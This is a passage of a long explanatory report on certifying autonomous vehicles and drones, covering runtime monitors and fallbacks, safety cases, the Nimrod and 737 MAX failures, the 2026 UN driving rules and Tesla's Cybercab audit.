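*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a fallback on a one-eighth-scale model car and a full-size electric van on a test track in Brunswick, Germany. The vehicle's four modes are full autonomy, supervised driving, remote control and emergency stop. A monitor orders the stop if the lidar finds an obstacle in a zone around the vehicle or if the camera image is no longer sharp enough. When the researchers put a translucent bag over the van's camera, the monitor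 requested a stop. Under the procedure, someone on site then clears the lens before a remote operator restores full autonomy.

The obstacle test is less convincing. The researchers drove the van towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s and report that the monitor requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". Taken literally, that is too late to avoid a collision, because a van braking hard at 7 m/s² needs 1.8 m to stop from 5 m/s and nearly 29 m from 20 m/s.

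Moving the monitor from the model car to the van took considerable adjustment. Sunlight and the van's extra lidars produced false points, so the researchers had to filter these out and recalculate the safety zone from test drives. The evaluation was qualitative, so it gives no miss or false-alarm rate for the adjusted monitor. It does show one way to handle an overcautious monitor. If a dustbin narrows the road and the van stops, the remote operator can allow a smaller safety distance and watch while the van squeezes past. That works for one van with an attentive operator, but requests to Waymo's remote staff piled up quickly during the blackout.

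### Pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her as well, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering firm that Cruise hired found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

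Pulling over is a standard minimal risk manoeuvre, and after a minor scrape it is usually better than blocking a lane. The car carried it out as designed, but the manoeuvre did harm because the software had misjudged the situation and chosen the wrong fallback. Staying put would have been right here, but during the blackout, Waymo cars that stayed put delayed an ambulance.

Auto GCAS needs only one manoeuvre because an aircraft nearly always has room above it. A car has no direction that is safe in almost every situation, so its software must choose between stopping and moving, and it needs working perception to choose well. Each additional fallback covers more situations but also adds another option that the software could choose wrongly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar conflict in aircraft that have to avoid both the ground and forbidden airspace. Separate safety functions are easier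 to verify, but one of them may pull the aircraft clear of the ground and into the forbidden zone. A combined function can find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it requires far more resources.

Hobbs and colleagues want every fallback to have what they call innocuity, meaning it has no unacceptable effect on the rest of the system. Their example is a lift that can't move while its doors are open. An equivalent rule for Cruise would have been that the car must not move after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The rule is easy to write and to verify in software, but few car sensors cover the area under the car.

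### Is it enough to certify the monitor?

Supporters of Simplex argue that an authority can certify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and leave the main controller uncertified however complex it is. Hobbs and colleagues call this a "near-term certification path". The argument is attractive because the certified parts can be small. Aniculaesei and colleagues, for example, built their van's mode switch as a state machine so that a program can search all its states for one that breaks a safety requirement.

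Such a proof covers only what the switch does after the monitor raises an alarm, and it holds only if delays between the van, its sensors and the control centre are negligible. It can't show that the camera check will detect a wet leaf or low sun. The monitor relies on information about the state of the world, and if that information comes from the same degraded sensors the main controller uses, the monitor has the same problem. Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera views was also a monitor, and in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave its warning too late or not at all.

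Bansal and colleagues' partial answer is a safety layer that only has to find solid surfaces of a certain size within a certain range, which a classical algorithm can do with known limits. The layer doesn't have to recognise pedestrians or read signs. A monitor can be easier to certify than the system it checks if its task is simpler and it uses a sensor that the same fault doesn't affect.

Even then, the main controller matters, because the risk formula multiplies everything by r, the rate at which the system gets into trouble. In the drone's case, r depends on the outages, but a poor main controller would add emergencies of its own. If the drone needed rescuing on one flight in 50 instead of one in 500, it would have ten times as many accidents with the same monitor. This supports the view of Hobbs and colleagues that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the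 main controller.

The drone's 49-second timer would be easy to certify, because a clock keeps working in fog, dust and jamming, but the detector that starts the timer is hard to certify. If the detector misses 5 percent of outages and the drone leaves its corridor in half of those, it leaves the corridor in 2.5 percent of all outages, 25 times a limit of one in 1,000. To meet that limit, the detector can miss at most one outage in 500. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 1,497 staged outages without a miss, and the tests must include realistic jamming.

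## How is the evidence combined into one safety argument?

The drone's operator can now offer a timer, an emergency landing, a programme of staged outages, and a proof that covers 64.8 seconds without satellites. None of these is enough to justify a certificate on its own, because each relies on assumptions that other evidence has to support. A safety case shows how the pieces depend on one another, so a reviewer can find any that are missing or too weak.

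### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system, such as "the drone is sufficiently safe on its delivery route". Engineers divide this main claim into smaller ones and explain why it follows from them. Evidence, such as a proof or a test report, supports the smallest claims. Every step also depends on assumptions, which the engineers have to write down. They often draw the resulting argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

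In a complete safety case, an assumption in one branch appears as a claim in another. The drone's proof assumes that the accelerometer error never exceeds 0.02 m/s², so another branch has to claim this and support it with bench tests. If no branch does, the proof may not apply to the real drone.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, and researchers worked out most of the theory in the 1990s. Safety cases spread to other industries partly because of accidents. In 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The inquiry led to safety cases for offshore platforms, according to the British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. Detailed rules had tended to follow accidents and lag behind technology, but with a safety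 case, the operator has to show why its own system is safe.

Airlines manage without a single safety case covering everything because commercial flying takes place in a stable, well-understood context. A drone flying between tower blocks near a possible jammer does not operate in such a context.

### Inside and outside the domain

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York give a detailed method for autonomous systems in their SACE guidance, updated in July 2026. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide it into one claim about safety inside the defined operating context and another about safety outside it. The operating context consists of the operational domain, the system's autonomous capabilities and the scenarios it will meet.

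For the inside claim, engineers identify the hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, a set of requirements and limits that keeps each hazard under control. They then show that the design satisfies this concept, from the whole system down to its parts. Black squares on the diagram mark places that need a further argument, such as a reason to believe the list of hazards is complete.

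SACE doesn't define "sufficiently safe", so the definition has to come from elsewhere. It also deals with one system at a time, so an operator could follow it carefully and still have no claim about a single jammer sending a whole fleet of drones into emergency landings.

### Leaving the domain, activity by activity

Stage 7 of the guidance develops the outside claim through six activities, numbered 22 to 27.

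Activity 22 is to describe the surroundings the system would meet outside its domain and analyse what could go wrong there. In one example from the guidance, severe weather blows a drone out to sea, where it loses contact with its base and landing on water may be the wrong response. For the delivery drone, the analysis would have to cover gusts above 12 m/s, outages longer than the guarantee covers, and both at once. Hawkins and colleagues concede that engineers can analyse only the conditions they can imagine.

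Activity 23 is to make sure that the system recognises the boundary of its domain. Its sensors may not measure the quantity that defines the domain, so engineers sometimes use a substitute. A car with a limit on rainfall can use the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers, provided that the wipers switch to rapid below the limit. In another of the guidance's examples, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, and its software simplifies this to winds below 12 km/h. That leaves a margin for steady wind, but an 11 km/h wind can gust above 20 km/h between buildings, so the operator would need separate evidence about gusts on the route.

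Engineers have to check whether the system recognizes the boundary when it approaches from inside, crosses it, approaches from outside and re-enters. In each case it might react too early or too late, raise a false alarm, miss the boundary, or hold on to its conclusion too briefly or too long. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues also suggest simulation and analysis.

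Activity 24 concerns transitions between a system's operating states. The system can be inside or outside its domain, and in autonomous mode or not, which gives four states and twelve possible transitions. Two should never happen, because in both the system starts operating autonomously outside its domain. Many of the others should be safe, but some are safe only if someone takes over in time. The guidance describes a ship that steers itself where the channel is wide enough and hands control to its crew where it isn't. It is dangerous for the system to keep control in a narrow channel or to hand over in a wide one when the crew isn't ready.

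In Activity 25, engineers choose a minimum risk strategy. A submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth can rise again, but a car can't change the weather, so it needs a different strategy. Satellites have safe modes, in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point their antennas at the ground and wait for commands.

Handing over to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's steering. If the delivery drone took five seconds to detect an outage and a remote pilot needed 35 seconds to take control, the pilot would have less than ten seconds to decide before the landing had to begin. The pilot would also need to know the drone's position from a source other than the drone's own estimate.

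The strategy depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the people who decide that are often not the ones at risk. With a drone, for example, the operator's engineers would be judging the risk to people on the pavement below. The guidance therefore requires a written record of which risks each group is prepared to accept.

Activity 26 is to show, by testing or proof, that the system carries out the chosen strategy. This doesn't show that the strategy was a good one. Cruise's taxi might have passed such tests, because its mistake was choosing to pull over.

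Activity 27 combines the results into an argument that the system detects when it is leaving its domain, stays safe outside it, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions.

### A safety case for the drone

The drone's evidence fits into seven claims, six about outages inside the stated range and one about conditions outside it.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
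| The drone stays within 50 m of its centre line for 64.8 seconds | Proof | The two limits below hold, and the drone knows its velocity when the signal ends |
| Accelerometer error, including tilt, stays within 0.02 m/s² | Bench tests and flight logs | Sensors in the fleet age like those on the bench |
| Tracking error stays within 8 m | Staged outages and simulation | The gusts resemble those on the route |
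| The detector reports an outage within five seconds | Staged outages, some with jamming | The jammers resemble those the drone will meet |
| The drone starts to land within 49 seconds of losing the signal | Verified timer | The detector has reported the loss on time |
| The landing takes at most 15 seconds | Test landings | The aircraft is in similar condition |
| In stronger gusts, the drone recognises the limit and lands with acceptable risk | Wind monitor and landing trials | The wind estimate is right and the ground is clear |

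Suppose the authority permits one breach of the corridor in 500 outages. If the first six claims all hold, no breach occurs, so the probability of a breach can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each claim fails, even if the failures are related. A detector that missed one outage in 500 would use up the whole allowance. If the authority gives the detector half of the allowance, it can miss only one outage in 1,000, and the number of staged outages it must pass without a miss rises from 1,497 to 2,995. The other half has to cover worn accelerometers, tracking errors and slow landings.

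The weakest claim is that the detector will report a loss when a jammer supplies a false position. The proof, the timer and the landing can't support this claim because none of them covers detection. Staged outages provide evidence only about the kinds of jamming the operator thought of. An attacker could use another kind, such as a false position that drifts too slowly for the cross-check to detect.

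Testing more outages with the receiver switched off would not strengthen this claim. The operator could add a camera that recognises landmarks, or it could narrow the certificate to exclude deliberately false signals. Narrowing the certificate is cheaper and honest, but the safety of people under the route would then depend on nobody sending such signals.

### The trouble with multiplying confidence

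An authority might prefer a single confidence figure for the whole safety case. Suppose flight tests and simulations each give 95 percent confidence that the tracking error stays within 8 m. If they were independent, both would be wrong only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so their combined confidence would be 99.75 percent.

But the operator may have used the same wind model to choose the test days and to run the simulator. If four of each source's five percentage points of doubt come from that model, both sources will be wrong together at least 4 percent of the time. The combined confidence is then about 96 percent, only slightly more than the 95 percent from either source alone.

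The parts of the drone's safety case share the accelerometer limit in the same way. Engineers used 0.02 m/s² in the proof and to set the landing timer, and they would probably use it in the simulator too. If the true error is 0.04 m/s² because the drone's tilt estimate is wrong, all three are wrong. The timer starts the landing at 49 seconds, and the drone has drifted 82 m when it reaches the ground at 64 seconds. With 8 m of tracking error, it could land 90 m from its centre line, while the simulator would have predicted a landing inside the corridor.

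Comparing against the satellite position before the outage could reveal the error, since that comparison doesn't rely on the same limit. Over 20 seconds, the two distance estimates would differ by 8 m, twice the permitted amount. If the tilt error was already present while the satellites were working, this comparison strengthens the safety argument more than another million simulated flights would.

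Multiplication also gives wrong results when several claims must all be true. If the operator has a separate 95 percent bound for the detector, accelerometer, tracking and landing, the chance that at least one of the four tests produces a false bound could be as high as 20 percent. Keeping that chance to 5 percent requires 98.75 percent confidence in each bound, which raises the number of clean outages needed to test the detector from 2,995 to 4,380.

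Confidence levels from tests and Bayesian probabilities don't even measure the same thing, and a proof has no percentage at all.

Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, for example with networks that link the probabilities of related claims. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when used by practicing safety engineers. Proponents usually offer one illustrative example in which the answer looks plausible. Until better evidence exists, it seems wiser for an authority to examine each bound separately and check which assumptions the bounds share.

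### Writing down what could be wrong

A defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim. It can concern the claim itself, the evidence or the reasoning that connects them. A flight log in which the receiver gave a false position and no alarm sounded would count directly against the detector claim. If the operator staged every outage by switching the receiver off, the reviewer can object that these tests are weak evidence about jamming. An accelerometer that passed on the bench may still exceed its limit in flight, because bench tests don't include errors in the drone's estimate of its own tilt.

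A useful record links each doubt to the exact part of the argument it threatens. The operator can then answer the doubt with new evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt open for the authority to accept or reject. No one should count the timer and the landing as working protection while a doubt about the detector remains open.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) argues that gaps in the assurance of AI-based systems keep it below the standard of conventional safety-critical systems. It recommends causal models of the system and its environment, which would allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

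A causal model for the drone would show, for instance, that tall buildings both block satellite signals and produce gusts, and that a jammer can both cause an outage and blind the detector. Engineers who list hazards one by one can easily miss these combinations. Like a list, though, the model can include only causes that someone already knows about. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain in complex systems, and they want developers to keep revising the argument and to be open about how strong each claim is.

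### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the broader causes of the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

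The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes several of the errors in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case stated that insulation covered the ducts carrying hot air, which implied that the ducts couldn't ignite leaking fuel. But the insulation had gaps, some of it was in poor condition, and parts of the ducts had none. The safety case estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, but the Nimrod fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. It also missed the danger from a valve that could expel fuel during air-to-air refuelling, although crews had seen fuel run back along the fuselage and re-enter it.

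Someone looking for reasons why the Nimrod might catch fire could have found these facts by inspecting an aircraft or asking the people who maintained it. But Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The contractor did record doubts, in reports that left over 30 percent of the hazards unclassified and 40 percent open, so recording doubts is not enough if nobody has to resolve them.

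Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases tend to become self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who write them argue that a system is safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a similar criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached, among the problems they both identify. Chris Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

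The temptation to assume the system is safe is at least as strong with an autonomous agent. By the time the drone's operator writes the safety case, the operator may have invested in the aircraft for years and flown it many times in good weather. Both can encourage the same belief that the aircraft is safe anyway.

### Replies to the critics

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind authors to look for risks. The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). A new name would probably have changed little unless people also reviewed the documents differently.

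The usual safeguard against biased authors is a reviewer who didn't help write the safety case. Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at York whose work the manual summarises, argues that the method fails if developers are skilled at building arguments but reviewers aren't equally skilled at attacking them. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the scrutiny still failed. Haddon-Cave also found that audits tended to examine the process of writing a safety case rather than its substance. So an authority has to check whether a reviewer is independent and has the knowledge, time and access to find a fault such as a gap in the insulation.

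Critics also worry that a persuasive argument may lead reviewers to think like the people who wrote it. Andrew Rae attributed this view to Leveson in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs under a different regime don't suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same list, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both regimes. This suggests that confirmation bias may depend more on the people and their incentives than on the format, but neither message includes data on how many errors reviewers miss under each regime.

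UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. To reduce oversights, it gives developers long lists of hazards, faults and common mistakes to consider, and it calls for independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a design or set an acceptable level of risk. A prompt about misleading satellite signals would require the drone's operator to address the weakest claim in its safety case or explain why the prompt doesn't apply. The operator could still answer poorly, so someone competent also needs to challenge the case.

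Reviewers can also compare a new argument with one that others have already examined. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) checks developers' arguments against reviewed examples such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, then evaluates the quality of the evidence. Wagner reports applying this to safety cases from several autonomous vehicle developers. Comparing arguments should make missing sections easy to spot. But Kelly warns that when every safety case in an industry begins to look the same, authors may be forcing their system's problems into a structure that reviewers have accepted before. This warning also applies to the argument patterns in SACE.

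### Do safety cases improve decisions?

Habli and colleagues looked for evidence that safety cases do at least as much good as other uses of the same money and effort, and concluded that the evidence for their value is weak. All three researchers also helped write the SACE guidance, so they had little reason to understate that evidence. The main earlier evaluation they found, by Rinehart and others in 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also examines opinions. An engineer who finds a safety case helpful may be right, but that opinion doesn't establish that it helps, since the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could have said the same before the fire.

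The lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. Few companies would pay to certify the same aircraft twice by different methods, and accidents are so rare that it would take years to see a difference. Most other safety methods also lack this kind of evidence, so Habli and colleagues think it is more useful to compare safety cases with rival approaches, such as detailed prescriptive standards.

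Habli and colleagues outline a study for aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a hazard log and with the documents required by an existing software standard. Researchers would first measure how well engineers understood how software could contribute to hazards, and then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for a familiar wheel-braking system but reduces such events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They acknowledge that the study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it.

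A smaller experiment could test the reviewers' decisions directly. Researchers could plant known errors in the evidence for a drone, such as an accelerometer limit that omits tilt error. Half of the reviewers would get a structured safety case, and the other half would get the same evidence without one. Researchers could then compare the share of errors each group found and the number of unsafe drones it approved to see whether the safety case helped.

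## Who audits the evidence, and under which rules?

A reviewer needs access to the data behind an accelerometer limit to find out that it is wrong, and can then keep the drone from flying only with the legal power to refuse it a certificate. Whether reviewers have that access and power depends on the kind of machine and where it operates. For cars, most countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a new model before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them afterwards.

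### What an auditor can inspect, repeat or refuse

| | Type approval | Self-certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides before sale | The authority | The manufacturer |
| Inspect | Documents, procedures and test data, as a condition of approval | Whatever the regulator demands once it opens an inquiry |
| Repeat | Tests before approval | Tests on cars already on sale |
| Refuse | Approval | Nothing before sale, though the regulator can force a recall later |

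Type approval gives an auditor more leverage, because a manufacturer that withholds evidence can't sell the car. But the auditor still has to ask for the right evidence. Suppose the drone's operator reports 2,995 staged outages without a breach of the corridor. If it recorded 30 breaches as clean flights, an auditor who checks 300 logs at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance is only 10 percent if it mislabelled a single breach, yet one breach is enough to invalidate the claim. The auditor therefore needs every log, and independent software to recalculate how far the drone strayed in each.

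An auditor can repeat the drone's 64.8-second proof in minutes, but repeating all the staged outages would take 50 hours of flying. An auditor who repeated only 100 outages would learn little about the failure rate. Those flights would be more informative if the auditor measured something observable in every outage, such as how long the drone takes to detect it, and chose kinds of jamming that the operator didn't try.

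Approval by an authority doesn't make the review fully independent. European authorities often leave testing to private companies called technical services, which the manufacturer pays. A manufacturer can also choose the EU country where it applies for approval, and it has little reason to pick the strictest one.

### The UN rules of June 2026

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

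Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of GTR 26, explains that the manufacturer must run a safety management system. This system consists of the procedures and responsibilities that keep the car safe from development until after deployment, and internal and external auditors examine it periodically. The manufacturer must also write a safety case and support it with simulations, track tests and road tests. The authorities judge whether this evidence is suitable, and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

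Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of amendments to GTR 26 from June, lists a new duty to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. A manufacturer that simulates fog by blending the whole image with grey would have to disclose that limit, and an auditor could then ask for tests in real fog. The amendments also clarify that several track-test provisions apply only when someone conducts or requires a confirmatory test, so an assessor can apparently accept a car without one.

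After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car carries a data recorder, and the June amendments require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 30 m/s, a car travels 210 m in the seven seconds before a crash. The images should show whether the sun was glaring into the camera, but may not show when dirt began to build up on the lens.

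According to a UN record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. That is reasonable for a machine that meets more situations than anyone can list, but it makes the quality of the audit critical, as the Nimrod case showed.

Mutual recognition means that a poor audit in one country can affect many others. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that accept another country's approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. This avoids repeating work, but an accepting country may have nobody able to notice what the first audit missed.

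### Failures, fallback and a missing threshold

The June amendments require the manufacturer to describe how each automated feature responds to failures. The response can be a fallback, redundancy, a mix of different systems or the removal of some automated functions. The fallback is meant to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

The manufacturer also has to declare the operational domain, including weather and lighting. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE, says that when a car leaves this domain, the system must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it can call on a person to take over.

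The rules don't appear to set a numerical threshold for degraded conditions, such as a minimum visibility or a maximum rainfall. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft, and the published summaries of later amendments don't mention such a threshold. The summaries do mention that the June amendments put deceleration limits for fallback in an annex table. A related proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, gives the limit as 4 m/s².

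An inspector can't determine how fast a car may drive in fog from its braking limit alone, because the safe speed also depends on the range of its sensors. The manufacturer has to work out that range for a given fog, and the authority has to decide whether to accept the result. A required method for measuring the range would make results easier to compare. Assuming the same range for every car would be a poor substitute, because fog affects cameras and radar differently.

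The rules for reporting failed fallbacks also have a gap. A manufacturer must report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and didn't. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the text doesn't require the manufacturer to report a failed fallback if the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. Many of the Waymo cars that blocked San Francisco intersections during the blackout might therefore not count as failed fallbacks, although other reporting duties could still apply.

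It is also unclear how much degradation a manufacturer has to report. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification on reporting of unreasonable risks to safety* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers would have to report a loss of performance beyond "expected variability or acceptable degradation". Without an agreed figure for acceptable degradation, one manufacturer could report a loss of camera range that another would not.

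The guidance document is meant to settle such questions, but it is still a draft. The UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In papers from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain listed open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what a car must do after reaching one. It also found that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. In a further paper, Britain raised the possibility of new rules for what a car does when expected remote help doesn't arrive, which would address the main problem in the San Francisco blackout.

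R185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News instead reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month. GTR 26 doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its own rules, or give written notice of why it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

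### The European Union's existing regulation

The EU already had its own rules for how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Like the UN rules, the regulation combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents and management system with tests and reporting after deployment.

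The original 2022 text also gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. RAND's figure for American drivers works out to about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours at its assumed speed of 25 miles an hour. The EU figure is therefore stricter, but demonstrating it from driving data alone, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 30 million hours without a death.

The figure also combines all conditions. If one hour in 100 is foggy and the car never kills anyone in clear weather, it could cause one death per 100,000 foggy hours and still meet the overall target. An authority concerned about fog has to ask for a separate figure for foggy conditions.

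### Tesla's Cybercab

American vehicle safety standards have to be specific and objective, so a manufacturer can test a brake or a mirror against them and certify the result itself. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives, so a car could meet every existing standard and still be unsafe in fog.

The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat driverless taxi, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, after certifying that they met every applicable federal standard. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit query into the process and data behind that certification. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), which opened the query, estimates that it covers 1,000 vehicles.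 The agency will also consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the car.

A company can instead ask for an exemption, but that limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* reports that in August 2025 NHTSA closed an inquiry into self-certification by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and that Zoox later received a temporary exemption for the commercial service it began in July 2026. Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs and argues that the car already complies, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

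Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that NHTSA then sent Tesla a special order, which requires answers under oath. One federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes. The agency asked whether people can drive the cars with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla had included those controls in the certification. If Tesla removes them later, it must explain how that complies with the ban on disabling required equipment. Failure to answer fully can cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*.

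Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions but asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the answers contains no information. NHTSA's lawyers can still demand a version for publication. For now, the agency can examine Tesla's reasoning, but independent engineers can't check it or point out a mistake the agency has missed.

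UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* describes a 30-page guide that Tesla published for emergency services. According to the guide, the Cybercab can drive in moderate rain, fog or snow. Like "bad weather" in a drone's certificate, "moderate" is too vague to test, unless Tesla has defined it in the documents it wants to keep confidential.

NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* that no reasonable interpretation would make the car compliant. Philip Koopman said in the same article that regulators could take years to resolve such a dispute while Tesla operates on public roads. Under type approval, such a dispute would delay the car's launch. The delay would protect the public from an unsafe car,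 but if the car is safe, people would go without its benefits.

### The 737 MAX: an approved function with one sensor

Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs before airlines can use them, but that didn't prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

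Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it within seconds. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering the tail movement directly, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real failure, pilots also faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Testing only the last step of a failure can therefore make recovery look much easier than it is. An operator would make a similar mistake if it tested the drone's emergency landing by pressing a button instead of corrupting the satellite signal.

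The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing extended MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to lower speeds and raised the largest tail movement per activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change, and that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about it. Even an independent engineer would have reached the wrong conclusion if the documents described a weaker version of the function. An auditor therefore needs a way to confirm that the evidence belongs to the version that will fly.

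The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. In the first crash, the faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so the new check would have caught it. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. In December 2020, Congress tightened supervision of the employees who review aircraft on the FAA's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

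Two sensors can show that something is wrong, but not which one is right. Detecting the disagreement is enough for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A drone with two conflicting position estimates has no pilot to take over, so it needs a third source of information or a way to land without a trusted position. European regulators also asked Boeing to develop a third source for the 737 MAX, calculated from other measurements.

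### European proposals for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They build on 2024 guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA places systems with more autonomy in a third level, which that guidance doesn't cover. A drone that decides when to abandon its route and land seems to belong in this level. Many higher-risk drone flights in Europe already need permission from a national authority, which would probably review such a drone too. But it would have no detailed guidance on how to assess the parts that use machine learning.

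Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their life. They have to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The Article sets no failure rate or range of conditions, so a developer could not tell from it alone whether one breach in 1,000 outages would be acceptable.

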